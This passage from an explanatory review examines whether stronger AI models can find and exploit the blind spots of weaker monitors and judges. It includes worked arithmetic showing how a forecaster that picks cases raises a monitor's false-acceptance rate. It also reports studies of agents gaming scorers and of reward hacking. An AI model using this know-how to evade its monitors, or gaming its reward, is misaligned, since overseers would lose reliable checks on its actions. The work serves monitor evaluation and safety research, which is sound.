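# How well can stronger AI models find the blind spots of weaker monitoring models?

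## What is a monitor's blind spot, and how could a stronger model find it?

Developers of AI systems often use one language model to check another. A monitor is a model that reads another model's output or actions and passes or flags them. A judge is a model that scores answers, either to evaluate a system or to provide the reward for training one. Judges and monitors read similar material and make the same kinds of mistakes, so evidence about one is usually relevant to the other. The checking model is often the weaker of the two. The stronger model may then predict, or find by chance, the kinds of cases its monitor misjudges, and bad work of those kinds passes unflagged.

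People have a model do the checking because they cannot keep up with it themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user to approve each command that could do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the difference is very large.

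Anthropic's first version of that monitor was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that saw the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a program. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete them. The monitor has to decide whether the request covered that deletion. It should block the command, because deletion is hard to undo and the user may have meant only the copies on one laptop.

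Monitors are often small "for cost or trust reasons", as Kezendirane (2026) puts it in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. Cost matters because a monitor may have to run on every action. The concern with trust comes from AI control, a field that designs safeguards meant to hold even if a capable model works against its users. A trusted monitor is one that people assume is not working against them, though it can still make mistakes. That assumption is easier to make about a weaker model, since people have usually used it for longer and understand it better, and it is less able to carry out a plan of its own.

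A weaker model may be able to check a stronger model's work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions, and all three checked steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps. But each model was checking work at its own level, so the result only suggests that a weaker model could check a stronger one.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

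A monitor usually gives each item it checks a suspicion score, say between 0 and 1, and flags items that score above a threshold. It makes a false acceptance when it passes something it should have stopped, and a false alarm when it flags something it should have passed.

Kezendirane measured both using a small agent that had to reconcile delivery orders and could inflate its own completion score without doing the work. Kezendirane replayed each episode to establish whether the agent had gamed the score, worked honestly and done well, or worked honestly and done badly. The monitors then read the same episodes, with the threshold at 0.5.

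| Monitor | Gaming flagged | Gaming passed (false acceptances) | Honest work passed | Honest work flagged (false alarms) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt A | 13 | 1 | 20 | 24 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt B | 4 | 10 | 43 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt B | 9 | 5 | 43 | 1 | 0.80 |

(One verdict on honest work in the second row was unusable.)

With prompt A, the Llama monitor caught nearly all the gaming but also flagged more than half of the honest work. Prompt B removed the false alarms, but the monitor then missed 10 of the 14 cases of gaming. The rewording made the monitor no better at telling gaming from honest work. AUROC measures that ability regardless of where the threshold is set. It is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kezendirane computed it against only the hardest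 honest cases, the failures in which the visible score overstated real progress. Gemini, the more capable model, did better, with an AUROC of 0.80, although with 14 cases of gaming the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.93.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore relies mainly on a partial AUROC, which counts only the thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.2. No threshold can separate good work from bad when both receive the same scores. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) treats this overlap in scores as a measure of how much work a cheap checker must pass on to a stronger one.

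The literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways. Anthropic uses "false negative" for a dangerous action that is let through. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which compares a judge with human graders on legal questions, accepting a wrong answer is a false positive (0.9% of cases) and rejecting a right one is a false negative (10.8%). *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false-alarm rate" for the acceptance of wrong answers. The usage differs because "positive" refers to whatever a system is meant to identify, which is trouble for a detector and a correct answer for a grader.

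### Where blind spots come from

A blind spot is a kind of input on which a monitor errs systematically, far more often than its average error rate suggests. For example, two monitors could each miss 10% of bad actions in different ways. If the first misses at random, the same bad action tried three times would get through every time only once in a thousand. The second might always miss one kind of bad action, which makes up a tenth of the total, and catch everything else. The average miss rate doesn't distinguish these two monitors, and it also changes with the mix of cases that reaches the monitor.

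Anthropic tested its monitor on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the monitor missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to permission.

Blind spots have at least three sources: missing knowledge, reliance on surface plausibility, and unfamiliar input.

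Missing knowledge is the easiest to demonstrate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user asking an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the matter, although one of them gave a price range. The answer was fluent and cautious and showed no sign of the error. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but the same judge flagged it when also given the passages.

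A better judge does not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues tried three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, and scored them by balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone. The best judge without the source reached 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst judge with it reached 0.775. The source in that experiment had been withheld, but a weak monitor may also lack a fact because it never learned it. A stronger model can then have information that bears on the verdict and that the monitor has no way to check. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research that found judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer.

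A plausible explanation can mislead a monitor even when it has all the information it needs. Cai and colleagues gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 29.7% with a plain one. They also rejected fewer right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and someone tracking only accuracy could easily have missed the problem. On average, the explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers but barely changed their ability to tell right from wrong. Explanations written to persuade did no more damage than plain ones. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient towards wrong answers in the main test.

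AI judges of computer code have a similar fault. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that they give too much credit for tidy naming, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that can be found only by reasoning through what the program will do. This matters for weak monitors because stronger models make mistakes that look more like correct work. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), the same checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, even though nobody had asked Qwen3-32B to mislead it. The weak model contradicted itself, while the stronger one carried an early mistake consistently through to the end, so the result read like a sound solution.

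Unfamiliar input is harder to identify as the cause of a blind spot. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four leading models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 AI-written answers to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the AI-written ones. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for this gap, because the judges had the reference solution and the marking scheme. Two human graders who marked 50 of the students' answers never differed by two points or more. The gap was wide for three of the judges and narrow for DeepSeek-V3.2, which graded both sets badly. The unfamiliar answers in this study came from students, so only an analogy suggests that a weak monitor would have similar trouble with the work of a much stronger model.

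Kezendirane describes a case closer to monitoring. Gemini caught all ten scripted examples of two kinds of score manipulation that its instructions named. It flagged no examples of a third kind, which no instruction named, in a first set of 5 or a new set of 25. It usually described the agent's actions correctly but classified the episode as an unfinished task, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The much weaker Llama monitor flagged all 25 when it had the full record, but all its explanations described things that had not happened, so its flags are weak evidence that it understood the examples.

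### Weak-to-strong oversight

The supervision of a more capable model by a less capable one goes by the name of weak-to-strong oversight. Its experimental history begins with Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI. People may one day have to supervise systems that are much more capable than they are, and no one can run that experiment yet. So the team let a small model stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels, to see the best it could do. The result is a fraction, the performance gap recovered:

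(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the large model's ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained by the weak teacher scores 75%, the fraction of the gap recovered is 0.5. GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. It did much worse at learning which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

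The fraction of the gap recovered has since risen a lot, at least on small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap in seven days of work on one pair of models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics (0.94) and partly to code (0.47). A production-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4 improved the score by half a point, which *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports as within the noise.

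These experiments test whether a strong model can learn more than its weak teacher knows. For monitoring, the question is whether the weak model's verdicts are reliable, which belongs to what Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, distinguish as scalable oversight. The experiments are still relevant to monitoring because the student may learn its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that a strong student could learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included. They expect this danger to be greater in future models, which will probably have a detailed internal picture of how people behave. A student that can reproduce its supervisor's errors has, in effect, learned where the supervisor's blind spots are.

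### Three routes to a blind spot

One way for a stronger model to find a blind spot is to predict the monitor's verdict before submitting anything. Predicting what another model will answer, or whether it will be right, is called cross-prediction. This method leaves no rejected attempts for anyone to notice. It is also hard, because knowing that a monitor errs on a tenth of cases is of little use without knowing which ones.

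A model that cannot predict what a monitor will miss can still search by trial and error, submitting something, seeing the verdict, and adjusting its next attempt. This requires access to the verdicts and enough attempts. In Claude Code, the agent learns when the monitor has blocked an action and why, which usually leads it to a safer way of doing the job. Claude Code also stops the agent and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Developers also search for failures to fix them. Apollo Research, a safety company, spent two weeks looking for attacks that the Claude Code monitor missed, and Anthropic says the fixes cut the miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

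How well a limit on attempts works depends on how tight it is. Wen and colleagues studied research agents that could submit answers to a scoring service as often as they liked. The agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem. A cap on submissions suppressed this only when it was very severe, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. The scorer had the correct labels, so the agents were exploiting flaws in the test, but the procedure would be the same for exploiting a judge's mistakes.

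The remaining route is for the monitor, now acting as judge, to supply the reward while the stronger model is in training. The model in training is called the policy, and reward hacking means raising the judge's score without doing the task better. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out a widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which makes the mechanism easy to follow. The policy writes several answers to one question, the judge gives each a reward r, and the method computes for each answer

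A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose there are eight answers. The judge gives 1 to three right answers and to one wrong answer in its blind spot, and 0 to four other wrong answers. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the four accepted answers and −1 for the rest, and training reinforces the accepted wrong answer as strongly as the three right ones.

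A random false acceptance would do little lasting harm here, because the next answer of that kind would probably score 0 and training would make such answers less likely again. In a blind spot, the judge keeps scoring that kind of answer 1, so training keeps reinforcing it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) traces this pattern to shortcut learning, in which an easily observed property, such as length, sways the judge more than quality does. The training formula doesn't depend on what the policy knows about the judge, so a policy can move steadily into a blind spot without intending to or representing the judge at all.

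## Why does a low average error rate not settle the matter?

Prediction, search and training all change which cases reach a monitor. The monitor's error rate usually comes from test cases that were not selected to evade it, so that rate may greatly underestimate its errors on cases that a stronger model has chosen.

### A monitor with a 2% error rate

Suppose a monitor falsely accepts 2% of bad cases. If a stronger model submits fifty bad cases, drawn independently at random, the monitor catches them all with probability 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 64%. But the monitor will also catch about 49 of the fifty on average, and somebody will probably notice.

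Now suppose the stronger model has a forecaster, meaning some way of guessing which cases the monitor will pass before it submits any. The forecaster picks out 60% of the cases that the monitor would falsely accept. It also picks, by mistake, 5% of the cases that the monitor would catch. Out of 1,000 bad cases, the monitor would accept 20 and catch 980. The forecaster picks 12 of the 20 and 49 of the 980, which makes 61 picks, and 12 of those 61 get through. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

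(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.197

The monitor is the same as before, but it now passes about a fifth of the bad cases it receives. This happens even though the forecaster overlooks 40% of the openings and four out of five of its picks fail. The ratio of its two rates, 60 to 5, multiplies the odds of a false acceptance by 12, from 2:98 to 24:98. A worse forecaster has a smaller ratio, so it raises the odds less.

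| False acceptances picked | Other bad cases picked | False-acceptance rate among picks | At least one in 5 tries | At least one in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 19.7% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 10% | 7.5% | 32% | 98% |
| 30% | 15% | 3.9% | 18% | 86% |
| no forecaster | no forecaster | 2.0% | 10% | 64% |

Five tries with the best of these forecasters achieve about as much as fifty random ones. Each try with the worst forecaster achieves only about as much as two random ones. These rates are invented, and it would take experiments to find out how well real models forecast each other's mistakes.

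The last two columns assume that the stronger model can keep trying after it is caught. Suppose instead that people shut the model down or start reading everything it does once they catch one attempt. Its chance of ever getting a bad case through is then the chance that the first one gets through, which is 2% if it picks cases at random and 20% if it uses the best forecaster. This rule is very effective against random attempts, cutting the chance over fifty tries from 64% to 2%. It is less effective against prediction, because the forecaster still makes the first try ten times as likely to succeed.

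A model that has only one chance can also wait for a case that its forecaster confidently predicts will get through. For example, a forecaster might recognise only a tenth of the false acceptances but wrongly pick just one in a thousand of the other cases. Two thirds of its picks would then get through, but the model would have to go through about 300 bad cases to find one pick. It could easily do that if it can draft cases with little effort, but not if there is only one way to do the harmful thing.

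All of this depends on the monitor having blind spots. If it misses 2% of bad cases at random, no forecaster can do better than chance at predicting which ones.

A lower average error rate still helps. Suppose a forecaster flags 60% of the monitor's mistakes and 5% of the cases it gets right. If the monitor's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, the share of flagged cases that get past the monitor would fall from 19.7% to 2.3%. But this assumes the remaining mistakes are no easier to predict than the ones the developers fixed, which may not be true.

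### Average-case and worst-case reliability

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) distinguishes expected risk, a model's average loss over inputs drawn from some distribution, from worst-case risk, its largest loss on any input. If a monitor's loss is 1 when it errs and 0 when it doesn't, its expected risk is its error rate, and its worst-case risk is 1 if there is even one input it gets wrong, however low that error rate is.

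By that standard nearly every monitor gets the worst possible score, so the strict definition isn't much use for comparing them. A measure between the average and the strict worst case is more useful for oversight. It is the highest false-acceptance rate on any kind of case that the stronger model could recognise and produce. The forecaster's 19.7% is one such rate.

Whether a low average error rate is good enough depends partly on the stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent is safe to deploy. The argument requires the agent to be right only most of the time, provided that the stakes are low enough that errors at the expected rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome, and that the error rate does not rise during deployment. If the same argument rested on a monitor's error rate, a stronger model that chose cases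 the monitor gets wrong would raise that rate during deployment, even if the monitor itself did not change.

Other settings include some catastrophic failure that must not happen even once. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) defines these as settings where a system has to avoid catastrophes while keeping up its average performance. Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so the paper proposes two substitutes: the failure rate on cases that somebody built to cause failures, and the difficulty of finding a new failure. Both depend on how good the search is. A search that finds nothing may have been a weak search, and whatever it does find is only a lower bound on the worst case. (Developers can also train a checker on the failures that a search turns up.)

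Random testing is a particularly weak way to search for failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares a system that fails once in a billion tries with one that never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. Such a rare failure wouldn't matter for most purposes, but it would matter a great deal if someone could find the failing input and submit it repeatedly.

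### What a clean test set proves

Developers sometimes report that a monitor caught every bad case in a test. This result puts an upper limit on the monitor's false-acceptance rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the monitor catches all of n independent bad cases with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. After 300 bad cases without a miss, the rate is probably below 1%.

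Here n counts only the bad cases, so a test on 10,000 actions, of which 100 were bad, supports an upper limit of 3% on the false acceptance rate.

A monitor that misses none of 300 bad test cases could still have a true miss rate of almost 1%. At that rate, a forecaster that picks 60% of the cases the monitor misses and 5% of the cases it catches would get about 11% of its picks past the monitor. To bring the upper limit on that share below 1%, the developer would need to test about 3,600 bad cases without a miss, and more for a better forecaster. These limits hold only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases.

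Scale is a problem even when nobody selects anything. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If query i produces some unwanted behaviour with probability p_i, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

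If every p_i is 0.02 and n = 50, this gives the 64% from before. In practice the probabilities are very unequal, and much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries. So Jones and colleagues estimate a probability for each test query, including queries that produced nothing bad when first tried. They then use the ten highest estimates to extrapolate how the maximum will grow with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests.

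The method improves on counting failures. It was tested on model behavior rather than monitors' misses, but it should also work for a monitor whose verdict on the same case varies from run to run. It assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and a stronger model that chooses its cases breaks that assumption too.

A developer could avoid sampling by testing every case up to a certain size. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. A complete check would catch isolated failures below that size that sampling can miss. But the horizon depends on how the question is worded. For one model, Qwen2.5-14B, it was 26 with one prompt and 43 with another. It is also hard to see how anyone could list every action an agent might take.

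Another option is to check for blind spots with mathematical proof. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins (2026) examined three classifiers of toxic text that had scored well in ordinary tests. Kezins marked out a region around known harmful prompts in each classifier's internal representation of text, then checked formally whether the classifier would accept any point inside it as harmless. With box-shaped regions, all three classifiers accepted at least one such point in every configuration. A point in such a region may not correspond to any sentence someone could write, so the result rules out a guarantee that the classifiers catch everything in these regions but doesn't show that anyone could exploit the gap.

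### Judges on outputs they were not validated on

The cases that reach a monitor can also change simply because the developer replaces the model it checks. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how this affects judges' accuracy. They trained judges to pick the right answer from a pair written by the same model, one right and one wrong. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer when the pair was shown in both orders. They then took judges trained on weaker models' answers and tested them on stronger models' answers to questions not seen in training.

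The judges' accuracy fell in every case on stronger models' answers, by 1 to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics and by less than 2 on a broad test of knowledge. The best mathematics judge dropped from 71.4% to 65.2%. The same models also did 3 to 5 points worse on the stronger answers before they were trained as judges, so part of the fall is probably because stronger models' answers are harder to judge. Training on the stronger answers instead brought the best judge back to 71.1%. If nobody is selecting the inputs, a judge's accuracy seems to fall by a few points when it judges a new model's answers.

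*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, March 2026) found much lower accuracy in safety judges, which decide whether a model's reply to a harmful request is itself harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) had validated one of these judges, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, on about 600 replies, and it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this judge and three others on replies to 100 of the HarmBench requests. It varied the model that wrote the reply (four models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters), how the request was submitted (plainly or through one of four automated attacks) and the subject of the request.

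The study relies on 6,642 human labels. The researchers made 2,370 of them, and hired labellers who had passed a quiz made the other 4,272. Each label was a score from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

Schwinn and colleagues compared the judges on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 58% of Gemma 27B's replies to plain requests and 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Moving the threshold would not have fixed the judges' poor accuracy. The AUROC of another judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack. The paper gives the average accuracy of all the judges as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from the larger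 ones, so the strength of the models doesn't explain the poor results.

The fall from 93% to 45% can't all be attributed to the change of model. Human labelling is expensive, so the researchers had people label only the replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of these, or 22%, as harmful. The filter had therefore removed most of the easy cases, such as flat refusals, before the test began, and the harmless half of the balanced set consisted entirely of StrongREJECT's false alarms. The study can't separate the effect of this filter from the effect of new models and attacks. But the filter is itself an example of selection, and the HarmBench judge performed at about chance level on the filtered replies even though nobody had chosen them to defeat it.

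The accuracy figures also combine false alarms with false acceptances, and a set built from another judge's false alarms will tend to produce more false alarms. For false acceptances alone, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reported earlier that small changes, such as a different style of output, raised the rate at which safety judges passed harmful content by up to 24 percentage points.

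The choice of test requests can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. When Schwinn and colleagues kept only the 41 requests on which the judges had done best, average accuracy rose to 70%. They chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so some of the gain is probably luck.

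## Can one model predict where another will go wrong?

Even a rough prediction of a monitor's mistakes would help a stronger model choose its cases. Researchers have tested how well models predict each other, mostly with models that answer questions. The results are relevant to monitors because a monitor's verdict is also an answer to a question. But none of these experiments involved a strong model predicting the errors of a weaker model that was monitoring it.

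Much of this work looks for privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that no outside model can get from its behaviour alone. Privileged access would protect a monitor to some extent, because a stronger model could not predict mistakes that depended on such information, no matter how much of the monitor's record it studied.

### How a cross-prediction experiment works

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a test for privileged access that later studies have copied. It has four steps:

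1. Give the target model many prompts and record what it does. A prompt might ask for the next number in a sequence.
2. Turn each record into a question about the target, such as whether its answer to that prompt would be an even number.
3. Train the target on these questions, and train a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the target.
4. Ask both models about prompts from datasets that neither saw in training, and compare their scores.

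Both models learn from the same evidence, so if the target still predicts itself better, it is probably using something the evidence does not contain. The models have to predict a property of the target's answer, such as its second character, because a target that had to predict its whole answer could simply respond to the prompt as usual. They must reply without writing out any reasoning first.

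In this experiment, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Since this advantage held in both directions, it wasn't just a matter of one model being a better forecaster in general. More examples didn't help GPT-4o much either, as its accuracy on Llama stopped improving at roughly 35% after about 10,000 examples.

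Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

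A stronger model that studies its monitor is, like GPT-4o, predicting another model's behaviour. These results suggest it would do poorly, although second characters and even numbers have little to do with a monitor's mistakes. Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could predict if Llama's answer would change in response to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", which is closer to an error of judgement. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would score 50%, so the outside model had no disadvantage on this test.

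The models could not predict features of their own longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story. A monitor that reasons at length before giving a verdict might be hard to predict for the same reason, but the experiment did not include one.

### Forecasting right and wrong answers

To find a blind spot, a forecaster needs to predict whether the other model will be right, which may not require predicting its exact answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) call any system that estimates the chance that an answer is right a "correctness model". They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to forecast, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. They used about 10,000 questions for training and 3,500 for testing, all from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Llama's forecasts about itself were right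 77.6% of the time and Qwen's forecasts about Llama were right 78.2% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own correctness.

These scores don't show that either model could pick out the questions Llama would miss. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a forecaster that predicted success every time would also have scored about 78%. Two forecasters that had learned only Llama's average accuracy would also have tied, so the tie is weak evidence against privileged access. The problem gets worse as the target model gets more accurate. For a monitor that errs on 2% of cases, predicting success every time is 98% accurate but finds none of the mistakes.

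When the forecasters could also see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge (it scores 83.5% on MMLU), which lets it recognise more wrong answers. But judging a visible answer is closer to grading than to forecasting. A model predicting its monitor's errors in advance can't see the monitor's verdict, so the experiment with hidden answers is closer to its situation.

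### What a record of past results adds

In the same study, a forecaster's accuracy depended more clearly on whose past results it learned from than on which model did the forecasting. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on eight models' responses to questions, each marked right or wrong. This general forecaster beat versions of Qwen3-8B that were each trained on one model's records, by an average of 2.2 percentage points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC.

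It also judged Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama's own untrained confidence did. The accuracies were close, at 82.2% and 79.8%, but the AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.58. Llama's confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones, which the accuracy figure doesn't show because most of the answers were right.

A forecaster may not need the record of the particular model it is forecasting. The general forecaster had never seen results from Phi-3-mini, but it reached an AUROC of 0.876 on that model, compared with 0.853 for a forecaster trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. Much of what it learned must have been about the questions and answers that tend to go wrong for models in general, which would make sense if models often share their errors. This knowledge carried over less well to a new subject. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the forecaster still ranked answers well, but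 its probabilities were badly off until the researchers adjusted them with 5% of the new data.

A capable model can use a record of another model's past results without any training. When Xiao and colleagues added five similar past results to the prompt, Qwen3-32B's AUROC in forecasting Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.725 to 0.796. Qwen3-8B did not improve with the same help. In nearly all of these comparisons, the forecasters could see the answer they were judging. When the researchers hid it, the shared record still raised accuracy by about two points.

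The small pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested what feedback does when the answers stay hidden. Three models forecast whether six other models would solve each of 100 mathematics and logic problems. The forecasters saw the problem and a short description of each target without its name, and after every 25 problems they learned which targets had been right. In one of the two versions, they also bet imaginary money on each prediction. They were right 79.1% of the time without bets and 81.5% with them, but with nine runs of each version, the difference could easily be chance.

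Todasco reads the result as a sign that models are good at knowing what other models know. But the six targets solved 95%, 90%, 95%, 22%, 38% and 97% of the problems. Someone who always guessed the more common outcome for each target, success for four of them and failure for the other two, would have scored

(95 + 90 + 95 + 78 + 62 + 97) / 6 = 86.2%

That beats both averages, but the forecasters didn't know the targets' success rates at the start, so it may be fairer to look at how they used feedback. Accuracy in the betting version rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the fourth, and in the plain version from 79.4% to 82.3%. A forecaster that noted each target's usual outcome in the first round and repeated it from then on would have scored about 86% in the remaining rounds. Over those rounds, the models averaged 83.6% in the betting version and 79.0% in the plain version. They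 may have learned mostly which targets were weak, and little about which problems a given target would fail.

The forecasters were more accurate when they bet more. They were right on 168 of the 170 largest bets but on only 74% of the smallest. However, at least one of the three models, Qwen 3 Max, tended to place its largest bets on easy problems and strong targets. Confidence that a strong model will solve an easy problem doesn't help find a weak model's mistakes, so the accuracy of the largest bets may not mean that a forecaster could wait for a safe opening and recognize it.

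### Why agreement can hide self-knowledge

A model could have privileged access to its own correctness even if an ordinary comparison doesn't show it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explored how this could happen with three models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal state at the end of a question to predict whether the target model would answer correctly, rather than asking the models for forecasts. One probe used the target's own state, and others used the states of different models processing the same question.

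On mathematics, probes that read another model did as well as the probe that read the target. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three targets. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, which a probe cannot raise by always predicting success. These results are therefore stronger evidence for the tie that Xiao and colleagues reported than their own accuracy figures are.

But on average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside model that simply predicted its own results for the target would be right about 80% of the time on facts, without knowing anything about the target. So Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the target's own state gave better predictions for factual questions in all nine comparisons, by about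 5%, but had no consistent advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared partway through the network and grew with depth, which would fit with each model retrieving the fact from its own memory.

To find its monitor's blind spots, a stronger model has to recognise bad work that the monitor would pass, so it needs cases on which the two would disagree. On those cases, its own success is a misleading guide to the monitor's. All the probes, including the target's own, also did much worse on questions where the models disagreed than on the full set. As a model becomes more capable, it fails less often, so its own failures become less useful for predicting where a weaker model will fail.

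### Two recent studies that disagree

Predicting how a model's behaviour changes with its input may be closer to finding a blind spot than predicting a single answer is. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a small program could produce. The program's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the system replaced these names with neutral letters, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

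Each experiment of this sort gives a model a claim to judge, which is that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it shifted it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 24,000 claims about themselves, and trained a separate copy of each on the same number of claims about the other model. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did.

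Stronger models did well at this task without training on the target. Given one transcript and a proposed edit, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.814 on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5.5 reached 0.819 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.793. Tools that describe Gemma's internal states did not improve any of these scores. So once a strong model has seen a weaker model's odd behaviour, it can predict fairly well which changes would remove it. The researchers had also filtered out unstable behaviour and edits with unclear effects. Predicting a mistake before it happens is probably harder.

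*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a large advantage for self-knowledge. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model has done or will do in its usual role as an assistant. The observer processes a conversation with the same weights that produced the assistant's responses.

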